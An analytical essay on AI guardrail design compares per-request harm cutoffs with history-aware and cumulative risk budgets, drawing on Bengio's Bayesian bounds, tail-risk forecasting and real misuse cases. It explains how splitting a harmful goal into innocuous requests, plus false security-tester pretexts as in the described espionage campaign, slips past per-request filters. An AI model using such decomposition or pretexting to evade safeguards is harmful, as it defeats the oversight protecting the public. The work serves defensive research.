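# Per-Request Harm Cutoffs and Cumulative Risk Budgets for AI Systems

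## Harm cutoffs and requests that pass one at a time

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually place a second program, called a guardrail, between the model and its users. The guardrail allows or blocks each request. A request here means one input to the AI system together with the answer or action it asks for, such as a question and its reply, or an instruction to an AI agent and the email the agent would send. Because the guardrail is separate from the main model, it can block things the model would otherwise have done.

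The simplest guardrail estimates the probability that a request leads to harm and refuses the request if that estimate is above a fixed per-request cutoff, C. Otherwise, it lets the user have the answer. With C at 5 percent, it refuses a request that scores 7 percent and allows one that scores 2 percent, regardless of what the same person asked before. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe the same mechanism without probabilities. The provider defines a set of permitted texts, and the filter returns a text unchanged if it belongs to the set. If not, the filter replaces it with a permitted one, such as a message that the model cannot answer. Many working guardrails are language models that estimate harm by grading text, while a Bayesian guardrail weighs competing hypotheses about what the request would cause.

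### Missed harms, false positives and dual use

A cutoff can lead the guardrail to pass a harmful request that scores below C (a missed harm) or flag a harmless one that scores above it (a false positive). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail flags, or of harmless sessions or accounts if it judges those instead. Lowering C reduces missed harms but increases false positives.

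Because harmful requests are rare, even a guardrail with a low false-positive rate can refuse far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A guardrail that catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and flags only 1 percent of the rest will refuse 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 percent of the refused requests are harmless. For this reason, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, assume that a provider can practically stop or escalate only a small fraction of harmless traffic, and they judge a monitor by its catch rate at a chosen false-positive rate. They keep that rate below 10 percent in their tests, but this is still a high limit for a large service, since it would allow up to 100,000 interruptions in a million harmless conversations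 a day.

Dual-use requests, which can serve harmless or harmful ends, make the choice of C even harder. For example, defending a company's network and breaking into it require much of the same knowledge. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask a certain question will use the answer to do harm. A guardrail's estimate based only on the question would be correct at 0.01 percent, yet the one dangerous person would still get the answer. A better classifier would not help, because nothing in the question distinguishes that person from the other 9,999. Lowering C far enough to refuse the question would mean refusing those 9,999 people too.

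### Dividing a goal

Isaac Asimov saw this difficulty long before there were language models. The robots in his fiction obey Three Laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being. In a footnote, Glukhov and colleagues recall a loophole Asimov described, in which several robots each perform an act that looks innocent to them, and together the acts poison someone. They don't name a story, but a poisoning of this kind occurs in Asimov's 1957 novel *The Naked Sun*, where an expert in robotics tricks a man's own robots into putting poison in his drink. No robot in such a plot knowingly breaks the First Law, because each finds no injury in its own act and only the person giving the orders knows the combined effect.

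Decomposition is the same manoeuvre with an AI system in place of the robots: someone divides one harmful goal into several requests that each look acceptable. Pramod and colleagues define it by two conditions. The requests taken together are enough to achieve the goal, and no single one of them is. Glukhov and colleagues write the harmful result as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each e is a piece that the filter permits and S is the structure that joins the pieces. A filter that works perfectly guarantees that every e belongs to the permitted set. It guarantees nothing about w, because S never passes through it. The user may keep S in their head, and the pieces may come from separate conversations.

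The formula also shows that the method works only if the user knows S and knows which pieces to ask for. A useful model must be free to output letters, and any forbidden text can be assembled from letters, but a person who can assemble it that way already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues concede this and say that the practical danger must be judged case by case. Decomposition is therefore most useful to someone who has the outline of a plan but lacks some of the parts.

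A measure of that usefulness is uplift, meaning how much more a misuser achieves with a given model than without it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compute it as a difference between two success rates on the same set of harmful tasks:

uplift = r(attack) − r(weak).

Uplift is the share of tasks an attacker completes with help from a strong model that has safeguards, minus the share a weaker model without safeguards completes when simply asked. If the weaker model can already complete every task, uplift is zero and there is little for the strong model's safeguards to prevent. Uplift is also zero in the letter-by-letter case. It may be above zero on harder tasks, where Brown and colleagues found decomposition effective.

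### Las Vegas and the 2025 espionage campaign

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Six days later the police announced that he had used ChatGPT in his planning. *Generative AI used to help plan Tesla Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* (Associated Press, 2025) listed three subjects of his queries: explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues use this list as their leading example of misuse through requests that each appear benign in isolation. The Arizona question fits that description well, since many people must ask something like it before every Fourth of July.

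ABC News (2025), in *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack*, reported from the same briefing that Livelsberger had also asked about explosives directly, including how much he would need. This weakens the example somewhat, because those questions were alarming by themselves, and a guardrail that judges one request at a time had a fair chance of giving them a high score. The popular version of the case, in which every query was innocent by itself, is therefore wrong. But his history did mix mild and alarming questions, and anyone who read all of it would take the one about fireworks differently.

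How much the answers helped him is also unclear. OpenAI told ABC News that ChatGPT had responded with information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. Two days after the briefing, Lazzaro (2025) pointed out in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question* that the police had described the questions but nobody outside knew the replies. Lazzaro added that a barrier to entry is sometimes a good thing, which is a reason to care about easy access even to public facts. The local sheriff said it was the first incident he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT helped someone build a particular device (NHPR, *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning*, 2025). The sheriff was describing ChatGPT's use, which leaves open whether the man could have managed without it.

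The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 comes closer to the pure form. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group built software that split its operations into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, and each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while human operators chose the targets and approved the major steps.

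Besides splitting the attack into separate requests, the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. Such a lie directly lowers the harm score of each request, because it gives a dual-use task an innocent explanation. The campaign is therefore poor evidence of how much an attacker can achieve by splitting up a task without also lying.

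The case is better evidence about detection. Anthropic writes that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, and sustained activity is visible only across a series of requests. At its peak the operation made several requests a second, far more than human hackers could make by hand. Over the ten days after detection, investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. This is a company's account of the misuse of its own product, and it does not specify which signals led to the detection. It does suggest that the record of earlier requests held information that the individual tasks lacked, and that defenders noticed this information only once the campaign was under way. Anthropic defends releasing such a model on dual-use grounds, arguing that the abilities that helped the attackers also help defenders and that its own investigators relied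 on Claude to analyse the data from the attack.

### Four rules

Saying that a guardrail needs a "memory" conflates two design choices that have little to do with each other.

The probability of harm can be estimated from the current request alone (a request-only estimate) or from the current request and the earlier ones on record (a history-aware estimate). A monitor that keeps such a record and uses it to judge later requests is a stateful monitor. With either kind of estimate, a rule can compare each one with a limit separately, or add them up and limit the total.

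A monitor can read a whole conversation without adding up scores across messages, as the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested show. One of them reads only the agent's current message, and another reads the whole conversation up to that point. Both raise a flag only when a single score reaches the threshold.

Combining the two choices gives four rules. The last rule uses the step risk, r, which is the probability, given the history, that the current request completes the harm. The rule's limit is B, the cumulative risk budget.

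| Rule | What the estimator sees | What the rule caps | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-request cutoff | The current request | Each estimate | Refuses a request that looks too risky by itself |
| History-aware cutoff | The current request and earlier ones | Each estimate | Refuses a request that looks too risky in light of what came before |
| Request-only total | The current request | The running total | Adds up the stand-alone estimates and refuses a request that would push the sum past a limit |
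| Cumulative risk budget | The current request and earlier ones | The running total | Adds up the step risks and refuses a request that would push the sum past B |

Suppose a person sends ten dual-use requests, each with a request-only estimate of 1 percent. A per-request cutoff of 5 percent allows all ten, while a request-only total with a limit of 8 percent blocks the ninth. The same limit would block a chemistry teacher's ninth ordinary question if each question had the same estimate, because the total doesn't account for whether the requests serve a harmful plan or a chemistry course.

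History can help distinguish a person assembling a harmful plan from the teacher. As the pieces of a plan accumulate, the history-aware estimate may rise past 5 percent, and the history-aware cutoff then refuses. The teacher's earlier questions may lower the estimate. But if the plan is spread thinly enough to keep the estimate at 4 percent, the history-aware cutoff allows every step, however many there are. A cumulative risk budget of 20 percent would allow five such steps and refuse the sixth. It would also eventually refuse an honest person whose work keeps carrying a small risk.

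Any rule that considers earlier requests or adds up their risk must define which requests it covers. The narrowest scope is a session, which is one continuous conversation with the system. An account includes all the sessions under one stable identifier, and a service includes all the accounts that a provider runs. A record limited to one session does not carry over to the next. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender can follow a user under a stable account, but acknowledge that attackers may change accounts. They also describe fraudulent job applicants who used language models at each stage of recruitment, from cover letters to interview answers. To find the pattern, the provider had to reason across many users' sequences of requests. Even a service-wide record omits whatever a person gets from another company's model.

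A wider boundary includes more honest users. Colleagues who share an account share its history, and under a service-wide budget, strangers can use up the allowance before someone asks a harmless question. Wrongly blocking an account is also worse than wrongly refusing a request, because the user loses the whole service rather than one answer. For each boundary, we need to determine which of the four rules stops a goal divided across requests, and how much honest use that rule also stops.

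## How a per-request cutoff works in a Bayesian guardrail

The most rigorous version of the per-request cutoff comes from *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, by Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors. Developers usually test an AI system on a sample of cases before they release it. Bengio and his co-authors object that a clean result proves little, because conditions of use may differ from those of the test and the system may recognise that it is being tested. As an alternative, they consider estimating the risk of each query or answer as it comes up and rejecting the dangerous ones.

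Nobody knows the true probability of harm. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024) therefore suggested that an AI keep track of every explanation of the world that fits the data, and refuse an action if even one plausible explanation predicts major harm. If the correct explanation is among them and predicts major harm, the AI would refuse even though it doesn't know which explanation is correct.

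Bengio, Cohen and colleagues turned the suggestion into theorems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence published in 2025. They compare the explanations to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory of the world. The others could outvote that member, but if the committee adopts the highest harm probability that any member gives, its figure can't be lower than the right one. A committee that admitted everyone, however implausible their theories, would forbid everything, so the method needs a rule for choosing members.

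### Choosing the plausible theories

A theory in this framework assigns probabilities to everything the system might observe, and also to harm. Each theory starts with a prior weight. As observations arrive, the system multiplies that weight by the probability the theory gave to them and rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1. The result is the theory's posterior weight. Suppose that four theories remain, and that they disagree about a request:

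| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1% |
| Second | 30% | 2% |
| Third | 15% | 8% |
| Fourth | 5% | 40% |

The system goes down the list from the heaviest theory to the lightest. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α (alpha) of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. With α at 0.1, it keeps the third theory, because 15 percent is more than a tenth of 95 percent, and drops the fourth, because 5 percent is less than a tenth of 100 percent. Of the remaining theories, the third gives the highest estimate of harm, 8 percent. The guardrail uses that estimate, and with a cutoff C of 5 percent it refuses the request. A guardrail that averaged all four theories by weight would get 4.3 percent and allow it.

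Lowering α to 0.04 would bring back the fourth theory and raise the estimate to 40 percent. If the fourth theory is true, 40 percent is correct and the earlier estimate of 8 percent was far too low. So α has to be small enough to keep the true theory on the list.

### Proposition 4.5

Proposition 4.5 of the paper gives the required size. Call the true theory τ*, its prior weight P(τ*), the observations up to step t Zₜ, and the context of the decision xₜ. If

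α < δ · P(τ*),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step t and for every context xₜ,

P(harm | Zₜ, τ*, xₜ) ≤ the largest P(harm | Zₜ, τ, xₜ) among the plausible theories τ.

The left side is the true harm probability, and the right side is the figure the guardrail compares with C. Delta (δ) is the chance that the guarantee fails. Someone who accepts a 5 percent chance of failure and believes the true theory started with 1 percent of the prior weight needs α below 0.0005. A lower prior weight on the true theory requires a smaller α, which means more theories can cause the guardrail to block an action.

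The proof depends on how far the true theory's weight can fall. Misleading data can push it down for a while, but the reciprocal of that weight doesn't rise on average when the data come from the true theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal to a share price that offers no expected profit. If the share had more than a 5 percent chance of growing twentyfold, a buyer who planned to sell at that point would make money on average, which contradicts the assumption. The true theory's weight therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever dropping below a twentieth of its starting value, so an α below that level keeps the theory on the list with at least 95 percent probability.

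The paper also has a simpler result, Proposition 3.3, for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. In that case the true hypothesis eventually outweighs every rival, although the theorem doesn't establish how many observations this takes. Conversations don't meet this condition, because people choose their next request after reading the last answer. Proposition 4.5 allows for this dependence. It also covers every possible context at once, so if the system does the Bayesian calculation exactly, a hostile user can't find an unusual request on which the estimate is too low.

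Its guarantee over time is also unusually strong. If a guardrail made a thousand separate estimates, each with its own 5 percent chance of being too low, about 50 would be too low. Here, the chance that any estimate is ever too low is at most 5 percent, whether the guardrail makes a thousand estimates or a million. Unless that happens, each action the guardrail allows has a true harm probability of at most C. But the guarantee does not limit how many such actions the guardrail allows or their total risk, so a system can satisfy the proposition at every step and still be very likely to cause harm eventually.

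### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a game small enough for exact calculation. The game is a "bandit" problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. There are 10 arms, each with some of 10 visible features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The player begins by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updates those weights after every pull.

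If any single reward exceeds a threshold E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set E at the best arm's mean reward, averaged over many random games. The player favours arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. This imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several values of C.

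| Guardrail | Harm probability compared with C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true one | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | The average over all theories, by weight | No deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C |
| Proposition 4.5 | The highest among plausible theories | Few deaths and little reward with α near 0, frequent deaths with α near 1 |
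| Proposition 3.3 | That of the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability | About as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low α |

The cheating guardrail is the most instructive of the four, because it knows the hidden list and makes no errors of estimation. Its deaths at C = 0.1 can't come from ignorance. A footnote in the paper gives the arithmetic: if each of 25 actions has a 0.1 chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is

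1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

This figure is the worst case the cutoff permits, not a measured death rate, since some of the arms it allows carry a risk below 0.1. Still, it would be badly wrong to read C = 0.1 as a 10 percent risk for the whole episode. To hold the worst case for the episode to 0.1, C must satisfy 1 − (1 − C)²⁵ = 0.1, which gives about 0.0042, a cutoff some 24 times stricter.

The stricter cutoff reduces the available reward. Given the size of the noise, a cutoff of 0.1 allows any arm whose average reward is at least 1.28 below E, while a cutoff of 0.004 requires a gap of about 2.65. Average rewards in this game are whole numbers, so the stricter cutoff rules out the one or two highest reward levels that the looser one allowed. The designer can work out the right C only because the game has a known maximum length.

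With α near 0, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail kept deaths low even at larger values of C, because it overestimated harm and rejected almost every action. This protection comes from errors in the estimates rather than from any limit on total harm, so it would shrink as the estimates improved. With middling values of α, the guardrail performed much like the plain average, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer.

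In another test, Bengio and colleagues let a player choose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, and checked how often the cautious estimate was at or above the truth. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, the proposition guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values of α, the estimates were still at or above the truth far more often than guaranteed. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, so a guardrail's average accuracy can be misleading.

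The bandit tests repetition and provides little evidence about decomposition. Any pull can cause the explosion by itself, and once the hidden list is known, earlier pulls don't change the odds that the next one will. But when a goal is split across several requests, the danger of each request depends on the others.

### What the context contains

Whether the Bayesian rule can catch a divided goal depends on what the designer includes in Zₜ and xₜ. In the simplest case Bengio and colleagues describe, the context consists of the current state of the world and the action under consideration. Elsewhere they give "current state and history" as an example of a context. The formula is also conditional on all observations so far. If those include the user's earlier requests, the guardrail's estimate takes them into account, and the rule is a history-aware cutoff.

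Suppose that a user has obtained four of the five parts of a harmful plan and now asks for the fifth. A good theory will give the fifth request a high harm probability when the first four are taken into account, but may give it a low one when the fifth is considered alone. Neither probability is a mistake, because they are conditional on different information, and the inequality in Proposition 4.5 holds for both. The theorem allows a filter to use earlier requests but doesn't require it, so a company could deploy one that reads a single message at a time, meet every condition of the theorem, and still allow all five parts.

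The definition of harm matters as much. In the paper's worked example, harm means that the next state of the world is harmful. By that definition, the first four parts carry almost no risk, so preventing harm depends on how the guardrail assesses the fifth, which the user may request from another account or another company's model. A designer could instead count any harm that ever follows from the conversation. The theorem allows this because the harm probability can be any function of the theory, the context and the data, but the theories must then predict what people will later do with the answers.

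### Whether the true theory is on the list

Proposition 4.5 assumes realizability, meaning that the true theory is among the candidates and has some prior weight. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bound for relying on this assumption. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with a language model's help, so the post has no authority beyond its arguments, but those are specific enough to check against the paper.

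Its claim that the guarantee is void, with no approximate fallback, if the true theory is missing is partly wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that, for independent data, the posterior weight still gathers on the candidates closest to the truth, meaning those that predict the observations best. This provides a fallback for the predictions but not for the harm bound, as an example in their appendix shows. A coin is fair, but the only two candidate theories are that it is biased towards heads and that it is equally biased towards tails. Both are equally close to the truth, and the posterior weight swings between them forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each direction.

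Suppose "harm" is heads on the next toss, and the two theories put its probability at 90 and 10 percent. Whenever a run of tails removes the first theory from the list, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm at 10 percent, while the true probability is 50 percent. This happens infinitely often, whatever the value of α, so the critique is right about the guarantee that matters here. A guardrail with a wrong list might still be safe if some theory on it is at least as pessimistic as the truth, but no theorem guarantees that the list contains such a theory.

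This is a practical worry for misuse, because a set of theories that all treat requests as unrelated could predict ordinary traffic very well, since people rarely split a goal across requests, and still misjudge a dangerous series of requests. Bengio raised a similar problem in his February 2024 essay. He wrote that the "really serious danger" is plausible hypotheses that the trained network overlooks, because drawing samples from the network will not reveal them. He proposes ensuring that the AI at least considers every theory in the scientific literature.

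The post also objects that the proofs need a countable set of theories, one that could in principle be put in a numbered list. This objection matters less because Bengio proposes to represent theories as computer programs. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so all possible programs can be listed this way.

The post's main objection is that the guarantee is circular, because verifying that the list contains an adequate theory of the world would require the knowledge that the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. This goes too far, because it is easier to include the truth in a very broad list, such as a list of all programs, than to pick it out. But such a broad list creates a problem that the post overlooks. Bengio's suggested prior halves a theory's weight for each additional bit in its description, so a true theory 1,000 bits long would start with a weight of roughly 1 in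 10³⁰¹, and α would have to be smaller still. Until the data had ruled out nearly every alarming alternative, the guardrail would refuse almost everything, as it did in the bandit game with α near 0. Known human theories would start with more weight, since a program could refer to them by a short index, but this helps only if the relevant theory is already known. The condition can therefore be met, but the resulting guardrail would probably refuse too much for anyone to want to use it.

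Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems. Others include computing the posterior efficiently, finding the most cautious theory while the user waits, and translating "harm" from ordinary language into something with a probability. They also ask what happens when a neural network only approximates the calculation. An agent might then learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator, and the theorem would no longer guarantee protection against cleverly chosen contexts.

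### The Scientist AI guardrail in 2026

The guardrail is part of Bengio's larger proposal for a Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where he is co-president and scientific director, is developing it. LawZero's *Research* describes a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. The guardrail may come before the full system, since The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* gives the immediate goal as a guardrail tool that could be attached to existing models.

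In July 2026 LawZero published a formal safety case for the predictor at the centre of the design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, keep a cutoff on each output but change what it measures. The guardrail now compares two probabilities of a harmful event, one if the system releases its answer and one if it abstains. It converts both to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. (The paper calls this threshold α as well, but it has nothing to do with the α that selects plausible theories.)

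The new measure can reverse decisions. If an answer raises the probability of harm from 1 to 2 percent, a 5 percent cutoff allows it, but the increase on the new measure is 0.70, which a strict threshold would block. If an answer raises the probability from 40 to 42 percent, the cutoff blocks it, although most of that risk exists without the answer. The increase on the new measure is only 0.08.

The 2026 guardrail also drops the most cautious theory. It uses the predictor's estimate of the ordinary posterior probability, which averages over theories, and relies on a conservatively chosen threshold to cover errors. This makes it similar to the posterior predictive guardrail in the bandit game. It should refuse less often than the Proposition 4.5 rule, but it lacks that rule's claimed bound on the true risk. Bengio and colleagues state that their safety result is relative to the posterior,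 and that whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards is a separate question. They still require a correct model among the candidates, and they justify this by arguing that natural language, mathematics and code together can express any known scientific model.

The predictor has no memory, so its output depends only on the current query. The paper counts this as a safety feature because a predictor without memory can't easily carry out a scheme over time. The surrounding software can include past queries in the context, but the paper makes this optional. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) quotes its research director, Iulian Serban, as expecting the system to analyse the "actions, responses and history" of other AI systems and block harmful ones, which would make it a history-aware guardrail. The same statement excludes deliberate human misuse from the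 safety case, whose main theorem instead concerns the danger that training produces a predictor that consistently underestimates harm. The proof therefore doesn't cover a person who splits a harmful goal across requests to an honest predictor.

Besides the threshold for each release, the 2026 paper defines a second one, A_safe, for the increase in log-odds over the whole deployment. If ten releases each add 0.5 to the log-odds of harm and the increases add up, the odds rise by a factor of about 148, enough to take a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 percent. Bengio and colleagues concede that many locally acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect, and that a developer must therefore check or assume separately that the whole deployment stays within A_safe. A developer who could show how the individual increases combine might divide A_safe among a limited number of releases. The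 paper doesn't show how they combine, and it leaves methods for tracking accumulated risk during use to future work.

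## How small risks combine

Requests that each pass a cutoff can still add up to a large risk through repetition, composition or a slow rise. Repetition gives the same harm many separate chances to happen. Composition combines individually harmless answers into something harmful. A slow rise happens when a guardrail limits how much danger each request may add but not how much has built up. Risk adds up differently in each case, so a rule that deals with one can miss another.

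### Repetition

If each of n requests has an independent probability p of causing harm, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

The left side is the calculation behind the 0.93 for 25 pulls in the exploding bandit game. The right side is the expected number of harms, which is close to the left side only when it is small. With a million requests a day and a p of one in a million, np is 1, but the chance of at least one harm that day is about 0.63, because some days have several harms and others have none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sets the two sides equal for this case in a footnote, but its answer of 1 is the expected number of harms rather than a probability.

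The bound np holds even if the requests are not independent. Suppose a thousand people ask the same question, and the danger of the answer depends on one unknown fact, such as whether the method it describes works. Then either all thousand answers are dangerous or none is, and the total risk is p. If the harms never coincide, the total is exactly np. Someone who doesn't know how the requests depend on each other can therefore use np as a worst case.

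According to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At that volume, keeping the expected number of harms to no more than one per hundred days would require an average harm probability of at most 4 in a trillion per message. A test of a billion messages would almost certainly find no harm at that rate or at ten times that rate, so it couldn't distinguish between the two.

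A cutoff is only a ceiling on p, and most requests fall far below it. The total therefore depends on how many lie near the ceiling, as a thousand independent requests under a 5 percent cutoff show:

| Harm probability of the 1,000 requests | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|
| All at one in a million | 0.1% |
| 990 at one in a million, 10 at 4% | 34% |
| All at 4% | Almost 100% |

The guardrail allows every request in the table. In the middle row, ten requests account for nearly all the risk, so a developer would learn little from the average over ordinary traffic. The upper tail matters most, and a small test will often miss it.

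Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to estimate this tail before release. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. They call the long-run share of harmful answers the query's elicitation probability. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the aggregate risk is

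1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

which is the repetition formula with a separate probability for each query.

The researchers chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects and had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries about each. For every query they computed the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model under test would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They then made forecasts using only 100 to 1,000 of the queries. They converted the ten highest elicitation probabilities in this small sample to scores, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the elicitation probability to expect from the worst query in 10,000 or 100,000. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect such a line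 for many distributions, though not all.

Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to elicit the harmful sentence. They used 1,000 queries to forecast the aggregate risk of 10,000 to 500,000 queries, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average (1.3 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of more than 300. For the single worst query, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Underestimates, which give developers false confidence, made up 34 percent of these forecasts, compared with 72 percent of the simpler method's.

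A 20-fold error is tolerable in an early warning because these probabilities span many orders of magnitude, but it is too large for setting a precise cutoff. Errors may well be larger in practice, because the simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests and both drew queries from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt. Counting one exact sentence also misses every other way of conveying the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues counted any answer containing a telltale keyword and correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half. Neither experiment measured harm, which requires someone to act on the answer.

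Later work by Angell and colleagues shows how much an ordinary test can miss. They put 313 openly harmful queries to five small models with public weights. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the queries when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent. These models had no separate guardrail, so the numbers don't carry over to a commercial service, but they show that a query the model refuses once may still have a small but nonzero p.

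Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and then give less weight to the answers that the alteration made more likely. With 500 answers, the method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the unaltered model would have only about a 5 percent chance of including a harmful one. The method requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has and outside testers usually don't.

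### Composition

Better estimates of each p don't solve the problem when the danger comes from combining the answers. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this compositional safety risk. It gives the harmless analogy of a person building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. No single answer is enough to build the robot, and someone who saw only the battery question would have little reason to guess the project.

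A history-aware estimate can recognise such a project because each request is evidence about who is asking. Consider a plan that needs five answers. Before any request arrives, the odds that the user is malicious are one in a million. Each of the five requests is ten times likelier to come from a malicious user than from an honest one. By Bayes' rule, each request multiplies the odds by ten, so after k requests they are

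odds = 10⁻⁶ × 10ᵏ.

The series risk R is the probability, given the history so far, that the whole series ends in harm. If a malicious user always succeeds, R = odds / (1 + odds).

| Request | Request-only estimate | Series risk R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.0099 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.09 |

With a cutoff of 0.005, a history-aware guardrail refuses the fourth request. A guardrail that uses the request-only estimate allows all five, and would even with a cutoff a hundred times stricter. Its five estimates add up to 0.00005, which is about 1,800 times too low. The bound np doesn't apply here because it requires probabilities based on the same information, and each request-only estimate leaves out the other four requests.

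The refusal at the fourth request also affects honest people. Suppose the malicious user is certain to send all five requests and an honest user has a one in ten chance of sending each. Out of a million honest users, about a hundred would send the first four, so the guardrail would turn them all away to stop one malicious user. Refusing at the fifth request instead would turn away only about ten, but the malicious user would already have four of the five answers.

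Multiplying by ten each time assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether the user is malicious, the earlier requests don't help us predict the next one. Real conversations often break this assumption. A student whose coursework covers the subject may ask all five questions because each leads to the next. If every request after the first is only twice as likely to come from a malicious user as from an honest one, the odds after five requests are 0.00016, far below the cutoff, and a guardrail that kept multiplying by ten would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 600. The guardrail can also underestimate the risk, because each question might be routine in a different profession while hardly any honest person needs all five. If the third request, given the first two, were a hundred times as likely to come from a malicious user, R would pass the cutoff at the third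 request.

The assumption that a malicious user always succeeds raises R too. If only one in ten malicious users would succeed with all five answers, R is about 0.001 at the fourth request and 0.009 at the fifth, so the guardrail refuses one request later. If only one in fifty would succeed, R never reaches the cutoff.

Small errors in the evidence matter most, because they compound. With a factor of 5 per request instead of 10, R is 0.003 after all five requests and the guardrail refuses none of them. With a factor of 20, it refuses the third. Nobody can measure these factors well for a plan that almost no one has attempted, and the starting odds of one in a million are also a guess. The example shows that history can reveal a divided goal, but a working guardrail would need much better numbers than a designer's assumptions.

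### Capping the rise or the level

In the table, R jumps by 0.0089 at the fourth request, so a rule that refused any request that raised R by more than 0.005 would stop the plan at the same point as a cutoff on R itself. But if R climbed gradually, the cutoff could stop a plan even though no single request raised R enough to be refused under the other rule.

Write R₀ for the series risk at the start and Rₖ for the series risk after k requests. The whole rise is the sum of the separate increases:

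Rₖ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁).

If a rule limits the risk added by each request to at most d, then k requests can add as much as kd. Suppose d is half a percentage point and each request adds 0.4 points to a risk that starts near zero. The rule allows every request, but after 50 of them the risk for the series is about 20 percent.

A steady climb like this requires weaker evidence at each step. Moving R from 0.4 to 0.8 percent takes a request that a malicious user is about twice as likely to send as a benign user, but moving it from 10 to 10.4 percent takes a factor of only 1.04. Requests late in the series may look nearly neutral on their own while the total keeps rising.

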